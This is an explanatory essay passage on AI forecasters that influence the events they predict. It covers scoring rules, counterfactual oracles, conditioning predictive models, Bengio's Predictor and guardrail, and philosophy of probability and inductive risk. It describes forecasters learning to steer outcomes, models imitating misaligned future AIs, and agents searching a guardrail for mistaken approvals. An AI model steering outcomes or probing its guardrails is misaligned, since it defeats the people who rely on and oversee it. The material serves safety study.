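The first term comes from the forecast's accuracy and is zero when the forecast is correct. The second comes from the forecast's effect on the event. In an earlier example, a bank's chance of failure was 0.3 + 0.6p for a forecast of p, and the only correct forecast was 75%. At 75% the first term is zero but the second is (1 − 1.5) × 0.6 = −0.3, so raising the forecast lowers the error. Training that follows both terms will therefore push the forecast up to 100%, while training that follows only the first will settle at 75%.

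Training by trial and error follows both terms, because it keeps whatever improved the score, for any reason. Choosing between versions of a model by how accurate they were after people started using them does the same. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes follows only the first term, because it treats each outcome as fixed and adjusts the forecast to fit it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analysed both kinds of training in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They proved that, under mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, a correct forecast between 0% and 100% almost never has the best score when a system minimizes its whole expected error. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, which is about the error of a forecast that is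 7 percentage points too high for one outcome and 7 points too low for another.

A different scoring rule helps only a little. Boeken and colleagues note that a 1956 paper on such rules explicitly assumed that nobody could influence the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructed rules that don't reward manipulation in a simple model of yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues found that rules for such events can make the error arbitrarily small, but the rule in their proof weights accuracy very unevenly. If each point added to the forecast moves the true probability by up to half a point, and the forecast must stay within one point of the truth, that rule would make accuracy about 65 times as important near 67% as near 50%. For three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

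Training that follows only the first term tends to produce a correct forecast, but not necessarily a good one. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct. A forecaster that starts just below 60% and repeatedly updates to match the results will end at 10%, while one that starts just above 60% will end at 90%. The forecaster may therefore cause a bank run even though the training doesn't favour one.

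Steven Byrnes notes in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that language models mostly learn from text that people wrote long before training, so their predictions can't affect the right answers. In his example of how influence could return, people secretly watch a model's predictions about share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which raises the price, but do nothing when it predicts a fall. Predicted rises then come true more often than predicted falls, and the model gradually stops predicting falls. Byrnes suggests telling the model when people have acted on its predictions, so that it can learn that their purchases raised the price.

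### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which removes the reward for steering even if training follows both terms. After the system produces an answer, a random device decides whether anyone will see it. Suppose the device hides 1% of the answers. A program later scores the system by comparing the hidden answers with what happened. People read the other 99%, which don't affect the score.

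In every case that counts, f′(p) is zero, so the second term disappears and the system learns to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Because the device is random, the hidden cases are otherwise like the ones people read.

In the earlier epidemic example, the chance of an outbreak was 0.9 − 0.8F, where F was the published forecast. If the chance is 90% when people hear no forecast, the oracle will answer 90%. People who read this take more care, and the risk falls to 18%. The correct public forecast would have left the risk at 50%, so the oracle's answer is a better warning, as long as its readers know that it gives the risk when people hear no forecast.

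A counterfactual oracle doesn't remove confounding. If a hospital asked it about pneumonia patients with asthma, it would report their low risk under the usual care. The hospital still couldn't use that answer to decide whom to send home, because such correlations are harmless only while readers don't change the treatment that produced them.

The hidden answers also have to stay hidden. Byrnes mentions the risk of a side channel, an unintended route by which an answer affects the world. For example, if a second copy of the oracle gave a similar answer to someone else, hiding the first would achieve little. Withholding an answer can also have effects. In a city that relied on a daily forecast, a day without one would be unusual, and the oracle would learn to predict that kind of day. If 1% of answers are withheld and scored, scoring 1,000 takes about 100,000 questions. Still, withholding a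 few answers at random is much easier than withholding treatment at random.

### Predicting what someone would write

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2023), examines how people could get useful work from a language model that only predicts text. Like Janus, they distinguish the predictor from the characters it predicts. The user supplies the beginning of a document, and the model predicts the rest. Someone who wants a correct proof might start with the title page of a respected mathematics journal.

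The model is then answering an observational question about how a document that starts like this would continue. A journal's editors reject many wrong proofs, so its name is evidence that a proof is right, even though the name doesn't make it correct. Here, the user wants the model to rely on this confounded correlation. The method is limited because no editor has checked the new proof, and the model may not know what a real author would have known.

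A more serious problem arises when the most likely author of the requested text is a powerful AI. Suppose one in 10,000 human papers solves some very hard problem, compared with one in 100 papers by future AIs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an AI wrote the paper depends on the request as follows.

| Requested paper | Share of such papers by AIs, before considering quality | Chance that an AI wrote this one |
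|---|---|---|
| An ordinary paper dated 2040 | 20% | 20% |
| A paper dated 2040 with the solution | 20% | 96% |
| A paper dated 2010 with the solution | 0.01% | 1% |

The 0.01% allows for the date being false. If some AIs in 2040 have harmful goals, an accurate prediction of what they would write might include a program that does damage when someone runs it. This can happen even if the model has no goals of its own, because the user turns its output into an action by running the program.

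Hubinger and colleagues considered this problem potentially fatal. They suggested describing situations in which a human is the likely author, as the 2010 date does. But this becomes less effective as users ask for more advanced work. If only one human paper in a million contained the solution, the last figure in the table would rise from 1% to 50%. They still considered careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from such models.

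### Asking whether a statement is true

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of forecaster, called Scientist AI. They worry that a system trained to imitate people will also learn human drives, such as self-preservation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, in more detail. The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

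To make this possible, the training data would distinguish facts, such as measurements and proven theorems, from claims, which make up most text. The data would record each claim as something that someone said. For example, one record states that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true even though the claim is false. The Predictor also has to estimate whether the claim is true, and it can use one underlying fact to explain what many people have written. If asked about a brilliant paper from 2040, it would judge whether the argument was correct instead of writing what an AI might have written.

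The Predictor must also treat its published answers as interventions. If it learns that the system will announce a 90% risk that a bank will fail, it may change its forecast for the bank, but not its beliefs about the past, such as how much money the bank held yesterday. Ortega and colleagues derived this rule for an actor's own choices, so a Predictor that follows it avoids self-delusion about its answers.

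The Predictor is trained on a fixed set of data, and developers are not allowed to reward or select a version for the effects of its answers. This removes the incentive to steer events. A later version can be trained on the observed effects of earlier answers, so influence could still build up across versions if the records didn't show which forecasts people had seen.

A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to release. If releasing a forecast of either 10% or 90% for a bank failure would make that forecast accurate, the Scaffold can pick 10% because it is safer. This choice affects what happens to the bank, so it is an action. Bengio and colleagues allow such choices but want them to follow explicit rules that people can inspect.

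The Scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it calculates

Δ = logit P(harm | do(release)) − logit P(harm | do(withhold)),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a chosen limit. If releasing an answer raises the risk of some harm from 1% to 2%, Δ is about 0.7. With a limit of 0.5, the Scaffold would withhold it. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 1.1% has a Δ of about 0.1 and would pass. But if 30 such answers each added the same amount, the risk would reach about 15%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that safe single answers don't guarantee a safe series, and that their analysis assumes withholding an answer is the cautious choice. In an intensive care unit, it might not be.

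### Guarding an agent

The guardrail could also check the actions of another system. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and the agent may proceed only if the predicted risks are below set limits.

For this, the Predictor has to estimate P(failure | do(install)). If engineers used to install risky patches only on their most reliable computers, the records will make these patches look safer than they are. Separating the forecaster from the agent makes the forecaster's answers easier to check but doesn't supply the missing causal knowledge.

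An agent can also search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful patches and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 100 different harmful patches has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built around the Predictor to future work.

For the Predictor itself, they prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

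P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If untrained Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. The proposal's argument is that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In its example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical replies to each, or 10,000 replies in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

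Bengio and colleagues present this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, R could be much larger. If one Predictor in 1,000 had a blind spot that caused all 10,000 errors together, R would be at least 0.001. The theorem gives conditions that would make training safe, but it doesn't prove that any actual training meets them. R and C can't be calculated directly in practice. The paper also gives requirements for sorting facts from claims, but no finished method.

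### Tools and agents

These designs leave decisions to people or other programs. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky argued that the difference between a tool and an agent matters a great deal, using Google Maps as an example of a tool. It works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can choose another. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the route itself.

The writer Gwern Branwen objects in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people ask for directions to follow them, so a navigation app's answers change the traffic. Suppose an accident has raised the travel time on a main road to 40 minutes. A side road takes 25 minutes, plus 2 minutes for every 100 extra cars. The app is right to send one driver down the side road, but if it gives 1,000 drivers the same advice, the side road will take 45 minutes. Although the drivers decide separately, together they carry out the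 app's policy. To advise them well, the app has to predict the effects of its own advice.

Karnofsky's distinction also relies on users rejecting bad answers. Branwen expects users to check answers less as they come to trust a tool, and expects competition to push them out of the process. If human review takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. In chess tournaments where people could use computers, humans at first improved the computers' play, but by about 2007 opponents were increasingly winning by exploiting the humans' mistakes.

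Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so in principle it can always do at least as well as a tool. This argument is about ability rather than safety, and it assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. Some of Branwen's examples, such as a network choosing which part of an image to process, don't require a system to have goals about the world. The point about experiments is stronger, since we may never learn from observation alone whether a drug helps.

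An automatic guardrail partly answers the argument about speed, since it can check an agent's actions without waiting for a person. But a company that uses one has still chosen to build an agent, and the guardrail would slow the agent down or block some of its profitable actions. Competition could therefore lead the company to loosen the guardrail's limits, just as it leads companies to remove human reviewers.

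## Whether belief itself should vary with its use

A system that only answers questions can serve many users if the same answer is right for all of them. The standard theory of choice assumes that it is. Probabilities depend on the evidence, utilities depend on what the chooser wants, and the chooser combines them only to work out which act has the highest expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this theory its best-known form in 1954. The theory supports the view that a new use changes the question a system is asked but not what it should believe.

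### One probability for a child and a monkey

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't keep values out of their conclusions. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

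Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied with the example of a batch of polio vaccine. A sample has tested free of active virus. A doctor is deciding whether to inoculate a child with vaccine from this batch, and a vet is deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. If inoculation is worth b when the batch is safe and costs c when it isn't, and p is the probability that it is safe, they should go ahead when p · b > (1 − p) · c, which means

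p > c / (b + c).

Suppose b is 1 for both patients, and the harm from a contaminated dose is 10,000 for the child and 100 for the monkey. The doctor then needs the probability that the batch is safe to be above 99.99%, and the vet needs it to be above 99.01%. If it's 99.9%, the vet should use the batch and the doctor shouldn't.

The hypothesis that the batch is safe doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, so a scientist who accepts or rejects it for every use will give either the doctor or the vet bad advice. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the monkey would then miss out on a vaccine that was safe enough for it. Jeffrey concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all, but should give both users the probability, 99.9%, and leave the decisions to them. On this account, the harm an error would cause affects what people do with a belief,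 but not the belief itself.

### One predictor for many decisions

Computer scientists have since turned this idea into theorems. Let a loss function ℓ(y, t) measure how bad it is to have taken action t when the outcome is y, where y is 1 if some event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with probability p, the best action is

k(p) = the t that minimizes p · ℓ(1, t) + (1 − p) · ℓ(0, t).

*Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) gives two examples. Under squared error, the best action is to report p itself, and under absolute error, it is to report 1 when p is above ½ and 0 otherwise. The rule k changes with the loss, but p doesn't. Someone who knew the true probability in every case could therefore minimize any loss, which is the starting point of *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022).

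Since nobody knows all the true probabilities, *Omnipredictors* (2021) set a more modest goal. A model that gives each case x a forecast p(x) is an omnipredictor, for a family of losses and a set C of competing rules, if every loss in the family satisfies

E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε for every rule c in C,

where ε is a small margin of error. Developers can train such a model once, and users can choose a loss later without retraining it, as *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) explains. Efficient methods exist for a broad family of smooth-enough losses. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) adds that if a second model's forecasts all lie between an omnipredictor's forecasts and the true probabilities, it is an omnipredictor too.

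The guarantee is only as good as the rules in C. For example, if 26.5% of a hospital's patients die, a model that forecasts a 26.5% risk of death for every patient is an omnipredictor when C contains only rules that treat all patients alike.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) presents a related theorem that users can do no better with calibrated forecasts than to act as if they were correct. The paper measures miscalibration by the most a user could lose by trusting the forecasts in any decision task with payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose a model always says 60% when the true frequency is 40%, and a user wins 1 for guessing correctly whether the event will happen. A user who trusts the model will guess that the event will happen and win 0.4 on average, but would win 0.6 by guessing that it won't.

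When there are many possible outcomes, full calibration is hard to achieve. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) requires only that forecasts let users accurately estimate the expected loss from decisions based on them. For users with a limited number of actions, this is as useful as full calibration. But according to *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025), if users always take exactly the best action, the number of examples needed just to check this requirement can grow with the number of features of the outcome that their losses depend on. The paper also points out that a model that always forecasts the average outcome meets the requirement, so forecasts that users can trust may still tell them very little.

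These results also assume that predictions and actions don't change the outcome. For example, inoculating a child doesn't affect whether the batch contains virus. Savage's theory has the same limitation. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, say it comes with a tacit warning to apply it only when the probabilities don't depend on the acts. The review *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that machine learning usually assumes predictions can't alter the source of the data.

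Kim and Perdomo (2022) relaxed this assumption in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. They proved that efficient omnipredictors still exist if predictions influence outcomes but not the features used to make the predictions. Users can then choose whether to forecast accurately or steer people towards good outcomes. But the model must predict what will happen under each possible decision, such as survival with and without radiotherapy. One set of probabilities can still serve every user, but it must be larger than a pure forecaster needs.

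### When the cost of error affects the evidence

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal. He wrote that a scientist who announces a probability of 99.9% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he still counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view needed a better theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it didn't resemble actual science. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

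Jeffrey's answer works for a person's private degrees of belief but is weaker for a report, since someone has to stop checking and write down a number. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion by considering how scientists must communicate their results. Suppose an adviser's evidence supports a risk of somewhere between 8% and 12%, but the official form offers only "below 10%" and "10% or more". To choose between them, the adviser has to consider which mistake would be worse.

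The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that such choices about inductive risk arise much earlier in research. One of her examples was the study of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, where pathologists examining the same slides of liver tissue disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Her later chapter *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* recounts how philosophers had tried to protect science from the influence of values by holding that only reason and evidence could justify theories.

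Suppose 50 rats receive a chemical, and 5 slides show clear tumours while 10 are borderline. A pathologist who worries most about missing a danger may count all 15 and report a tumour rate of 30%, while one who worries most about false alarms may count only 5 and report 10%. Unlike in the vaccine example, the judgment about which error is worse has changed the probability given to everyone who relies on the study.

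The pathologist could instead record that each borderline slide has, say, a 50% chance of showing a tumour, which gives an expected rate of 20%. Users could then apply their own standards, which restores Jeffrey's division of labour, but the pathologist has to do extra work and put a number on a visual impression. A model trained on the original yes-or-no labels will learn the pathologist's standard along with the facts about rats, and a user can't separate the two.

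### Knowledge, stakes and people

People also believe things outright and claim to know them, which raises a different challenge. In 1992 the philosopher Keith DeRose described a couple who plan to deposit a cheque on a Friday but find long queues at the bank. The husband remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on the deposit, he seems to know that the bank will be open the next day. If they will miss an important payment unless the money is in their account by Monday, he no longer seems to know this, although his evidence is the same.

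Suppose the bank is 95% likely to open on Saturday. Queueing now means a loss of 1, and finding the bank closed on Saturday means a loss of 2 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The expected loss from coming back on Saturday is 0.1 in the first case, so the couple should leave, and 50 in the second, so they should queue.

DeRose's explanation is that people use the word "know" more strictly when more is at stake. Jason Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath instead argue, in different ways, that the stakes affect whether the husband knows the bank will be open, a view called pragmatic encroachment. If knowing something makes it reasonable to act on it, and he can't reasonably act on this belief, then he doesn't know it. Critics of this view reply that he knows equally well in both cases, and that a person can have good reason to double-check something they know.

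The dispute is about knowledge and outright belief, and the 95% probability can stay the same on all three views. It should stay the same, because the expected costs already take the stakes into account, and someone who lowered it to 80% in the second case would count the stakes twice. Using 95% for small bets and 80% for large ones could also lose them money. They might pay $950 for a thousand bets that each pay $1 if the bank opens, then sell for $800 a single bet that pays $1,000 if it opens. The payouts would cancel out, so they would lose $150 whether or not the bank opened.

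Moral encroachment extends the idea to beliefs that may wrong someone. In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at a private club in Washington, and a woman who took him for an attendant told him to fetch her coat. Philosophers who discuss the case often add the assumption that nearly all the Black men in the club that evening were staff. Rima Basu and others argue that a belief like hers can wrong a person even when statistics support it, and that moral considerations can therefore raise the amount of evidence it requires.

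One reply is that she overlooked ordinary evidence. Suppose 95% of the Black men in the club were staff, and 98% of the staff wore a uniform, while no guest did. The chance that a Black man without a uniform was an attendant is then

0.95 × 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 28%.

But sometimes there is no further evidence, and the probability stays at 95%. Critics of moral encroachment can then say she was wrong to act on the statistic by treating a man as an attendant when she could have asked. Defenders respond that we can hurt people by what we think of them, as well as by what we do. Both sides can accept the 95% as a statement about the club and still disagree about whether it justifies a belief about Franklin. A forecaster can report such a number accurately even when a decision-maker has good reason not to use it.

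### Beliefs that help make themselves true

In the cases so far, holding the belief didn't affect whether it was true. The philosopher William James imagined a case where it does. A climber in the Alps can escape only by a dangerous leap, and he will make it if he trusts himself but slip if he doubts himself. James thought the climber should believe what will save him.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves made the example precise in 2013 by supposing that the leaper's chance of success equals his confidence x, so whatever confidence he adopts will be correct. As with credences about one's own acts, the evidence he would normally consult depends on what he decides. His expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 if he is 50% confident and zero if he is certain of either success or death. The two certainties are equally accurate, but his wish to live gives him a reason to prefer certainty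 of success. He can properly choose this belief for its use because the evidence doesn't rule out any level of confidence.

With slightly different numbers, accuracy and survival conflict. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 + 0.3x, where x is the climber's confidence. The only correct confidence is then about 71%, but a climber who is falsely certain of success will survive 80% of the time. A companion who watches him prepare to jump should forecast 80%. The false belief is useful here only to the person whose nerves it steadies, so it gives a separate forecaster no reason to distort its answer.

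Greaves also described a case, retold by Konek and Levinstein, in which pursuing accuracy seems to require denying the obvious. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her confidence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her total expected squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she becomes certain that no child is in front of her, her squared error about the first child is 1, but all ten will come out and she can predict this perfectly, so her total error is only 1.

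Joyce and Weatherson note that this is the only one of Greaves's five cases that poses a problem for every accuracy-based theory she discusses. Konek and Levinstein answer that it conflates the act of adopting a belief with the belief itself. We judge the act by its consequences and the belief, once held, by how well it fits the world. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective follows a man around a shop and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in his notes.

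Emily shouldn't deny that the child is there, by the standard of fit. If she denied it and the others came out, she would know that believing that all eleven children were there was more accurate than her own belief. Denying it might still be a good way to reduce her total error, just as taking a pill that causes a false belief might be a good way to win a prize.

The same distinction applies to training. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes scores forecasts by how well they fit those outcomes. Training that also rewards a model for steering outcomes treats its forecasts as acts, and would teach a model in Emily's position to deny the evidence in front of it. Scoring by fit is clearly better for a forecaster, although it can't help choose a forecast in James's leap, where every possible forecast fits.

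### Sleeping Beauty

Sometimes people agree on every fact and still disagree about the probability. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of waking and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes up, she can't tell which day it is. Some philosophers say her probability for heads should then be 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake up. Others say it should be 1/3, because over many repetitions only about a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

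Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, asked which answer is more accurate. If Beauty gives heads a probability of p, her squared error is (1 − p)² after heads and p² at each awakening after tails. Adding up the errors in each experiment gives an expected total of

½(1 − p)² + ½ × 2p²,

which is lowest at p = 1/3. Averaging them within each experiment removes the factor of 2, and the lowest point is then p = 1/2.

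| Beauty's probability for heads | Expected total error | Expected average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

Kierland and Monton consider both goals, and therefore both answers, permissible. In a version where tails creates a duplicate of Beauty instead of a second awakening, they favour 1/2, because they think people needn't take responsibility for the accuracy of others' beliefs. *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* shows that another way of adding up the errors supports "double halfers", who answer 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns it is Monday.

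Stuart Armstrong, who helped to devise the counterfactual oracle, tried to do without these probabilities. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, supposes that at each awakening Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she always buys at a price of x and wants her awakenings to earn as much as possible in total, her expected profit is

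½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should pay up to 67p. If she cares about the average profit per awakening within each experiment, it is ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and she should pay only up to 50p. What she should pay thus depends on how she values her other awakenings.

Her choices don't reveal her probability either. If Beauty wants to maximize the total, she will pay up to 67p whether she follows causal decision theory and believes that heads has a probability of 1/3, or follows evidential decision theory and believes it is 1/2. In the second case, she will pay that much because she treats buying now as a sign that she buys at her other awakening too. Armstrong concluded that probability was "the wrong tool" for such problems.

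He later revised this view. His post *Anthropic probabilities* says there are several such probabilities, each the answer to a different question. In 1,000 experiments, about 500 coins land heads, which is half of the experiments but only a third of the 1,500 awakenings. Which question is relevant depends on the decision being made.

Some critics accept the arithmetic but think only one of the numbers is the probability of heads. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* argues that people who answer 1/2 can agree to all the same bets as those who answer 1/3. On this view, two thirds is the share of awakenings that follow tails, and waking up doesn't make tails any more likely in this particular experiment. A commenter on Armstrong's post objects from the other direction, arguing that if copying a person is physically possible, small events of this kind must be happening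 all the time. A sufficiently clever observer could then find the right answer from how often things had happened in their own memories.

Betting arguments haven't settled whether the answer is 1/2 or 1/3. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) recounts that arguments from bets that are certain to lose money generally favour 1/3, but that some philosophers think people who answer 1/2 can escape them by adopting evidential decision theory. Shaw designed a game in which, he argues, answering 1/3 leads to the wrong decision under either causal or evidential decision theory. Armstrong's later view seems the most useful for a forecaster. Someone who knows that the coin lands heads in half of experiments and a third of awakenings has nothing more to learn about the coin, and only needs to know which of the two a user is asking about.

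### A model with room for only one answer

A forecaster trained on records may learn only one of the two shares. It will assign heads a probability of 1/3 if developers train it on a transcript of every awakening, and 1/2 if they include only one transcript per experiment. Developers make a similar choice when they decide whether a story that appears on a thousand websites should count once or a thousand times. The model can't correct for that choice later unless it has also learned how often each kind of record was repeated.

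Inductive risk can affect such a model through its labels, as in the rat example. Pragmatic and moral encroachment concern what to do with a probability, so they give developers less reason to change the probabilities a model learns. But a model that can't represent everything accurately must make errors somewhere, which is a further problem that Savage's theory doesn't consider.

Suppose three equally common types of surgical patient have 0.1%, 10% and 25% risks of heavy bleeding, and a model can give only two different forecasts. It can give the same forecast to the two lower-risk types or to the two higher-risk types.

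| | Merge the safer types | Merge the riskier types |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5%, 5%, 25% | 0.1%, 17.5%, 17.5% |
| Increase in squared error | 0.0016 | 0.0038 |
| Increase in average surprise | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Keep extra blood ready if the risk is above 1% | Wasted on the safest type | Correct for everyone |
| Keep an operating theatre free if the risk is above 20% | Correct for everyone | Fails the riskiest type |

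Neither precaution affects who bleeds, so one set of accurate probabilities would serve both decisions. If the model can give only two different forecasts, however, it can serve only one of the decisions well, and the training score determines which. Squared error favours merging the safer types into one forecast, while average surprise, which developers use to train base models, favours merging the riskier ones.

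*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) explains why a score can't be neutral here. Every proper scoring rule with bounded scores corresponds to a decision problem with bounded payoffs, and vice versa. Squared error, for example, gives equal weight to decisions with every threshold between 0% and 100%. The average surprise is unbounded but can be analysed in the same way. It weights a decision with threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 16 times as much as one of 20%.

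Confounding makes the choice starker, because the two users then need different probabilities even if the model makes no errors. In the first section's example, an insurer needs the two observational death rates, while the hospital needs the two interventional ones. A model that stores the seven numbers needed to fully describe the hospital can supply both pairs. A model with room for only two numbers has to store one pair or the other. Omniprediction doesn't help, because no rule for turning forecasts into actions can recover the missing pair.

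What this small model should learn depends on who will use it, although both pairs of numbers are true of the same hospital. Large language models have room for far more than seven numbers, but a score for predicting records rewards a model for learning about severity only as far as this improves those predictions, with no extra credit for being able to answer the hospital's question.
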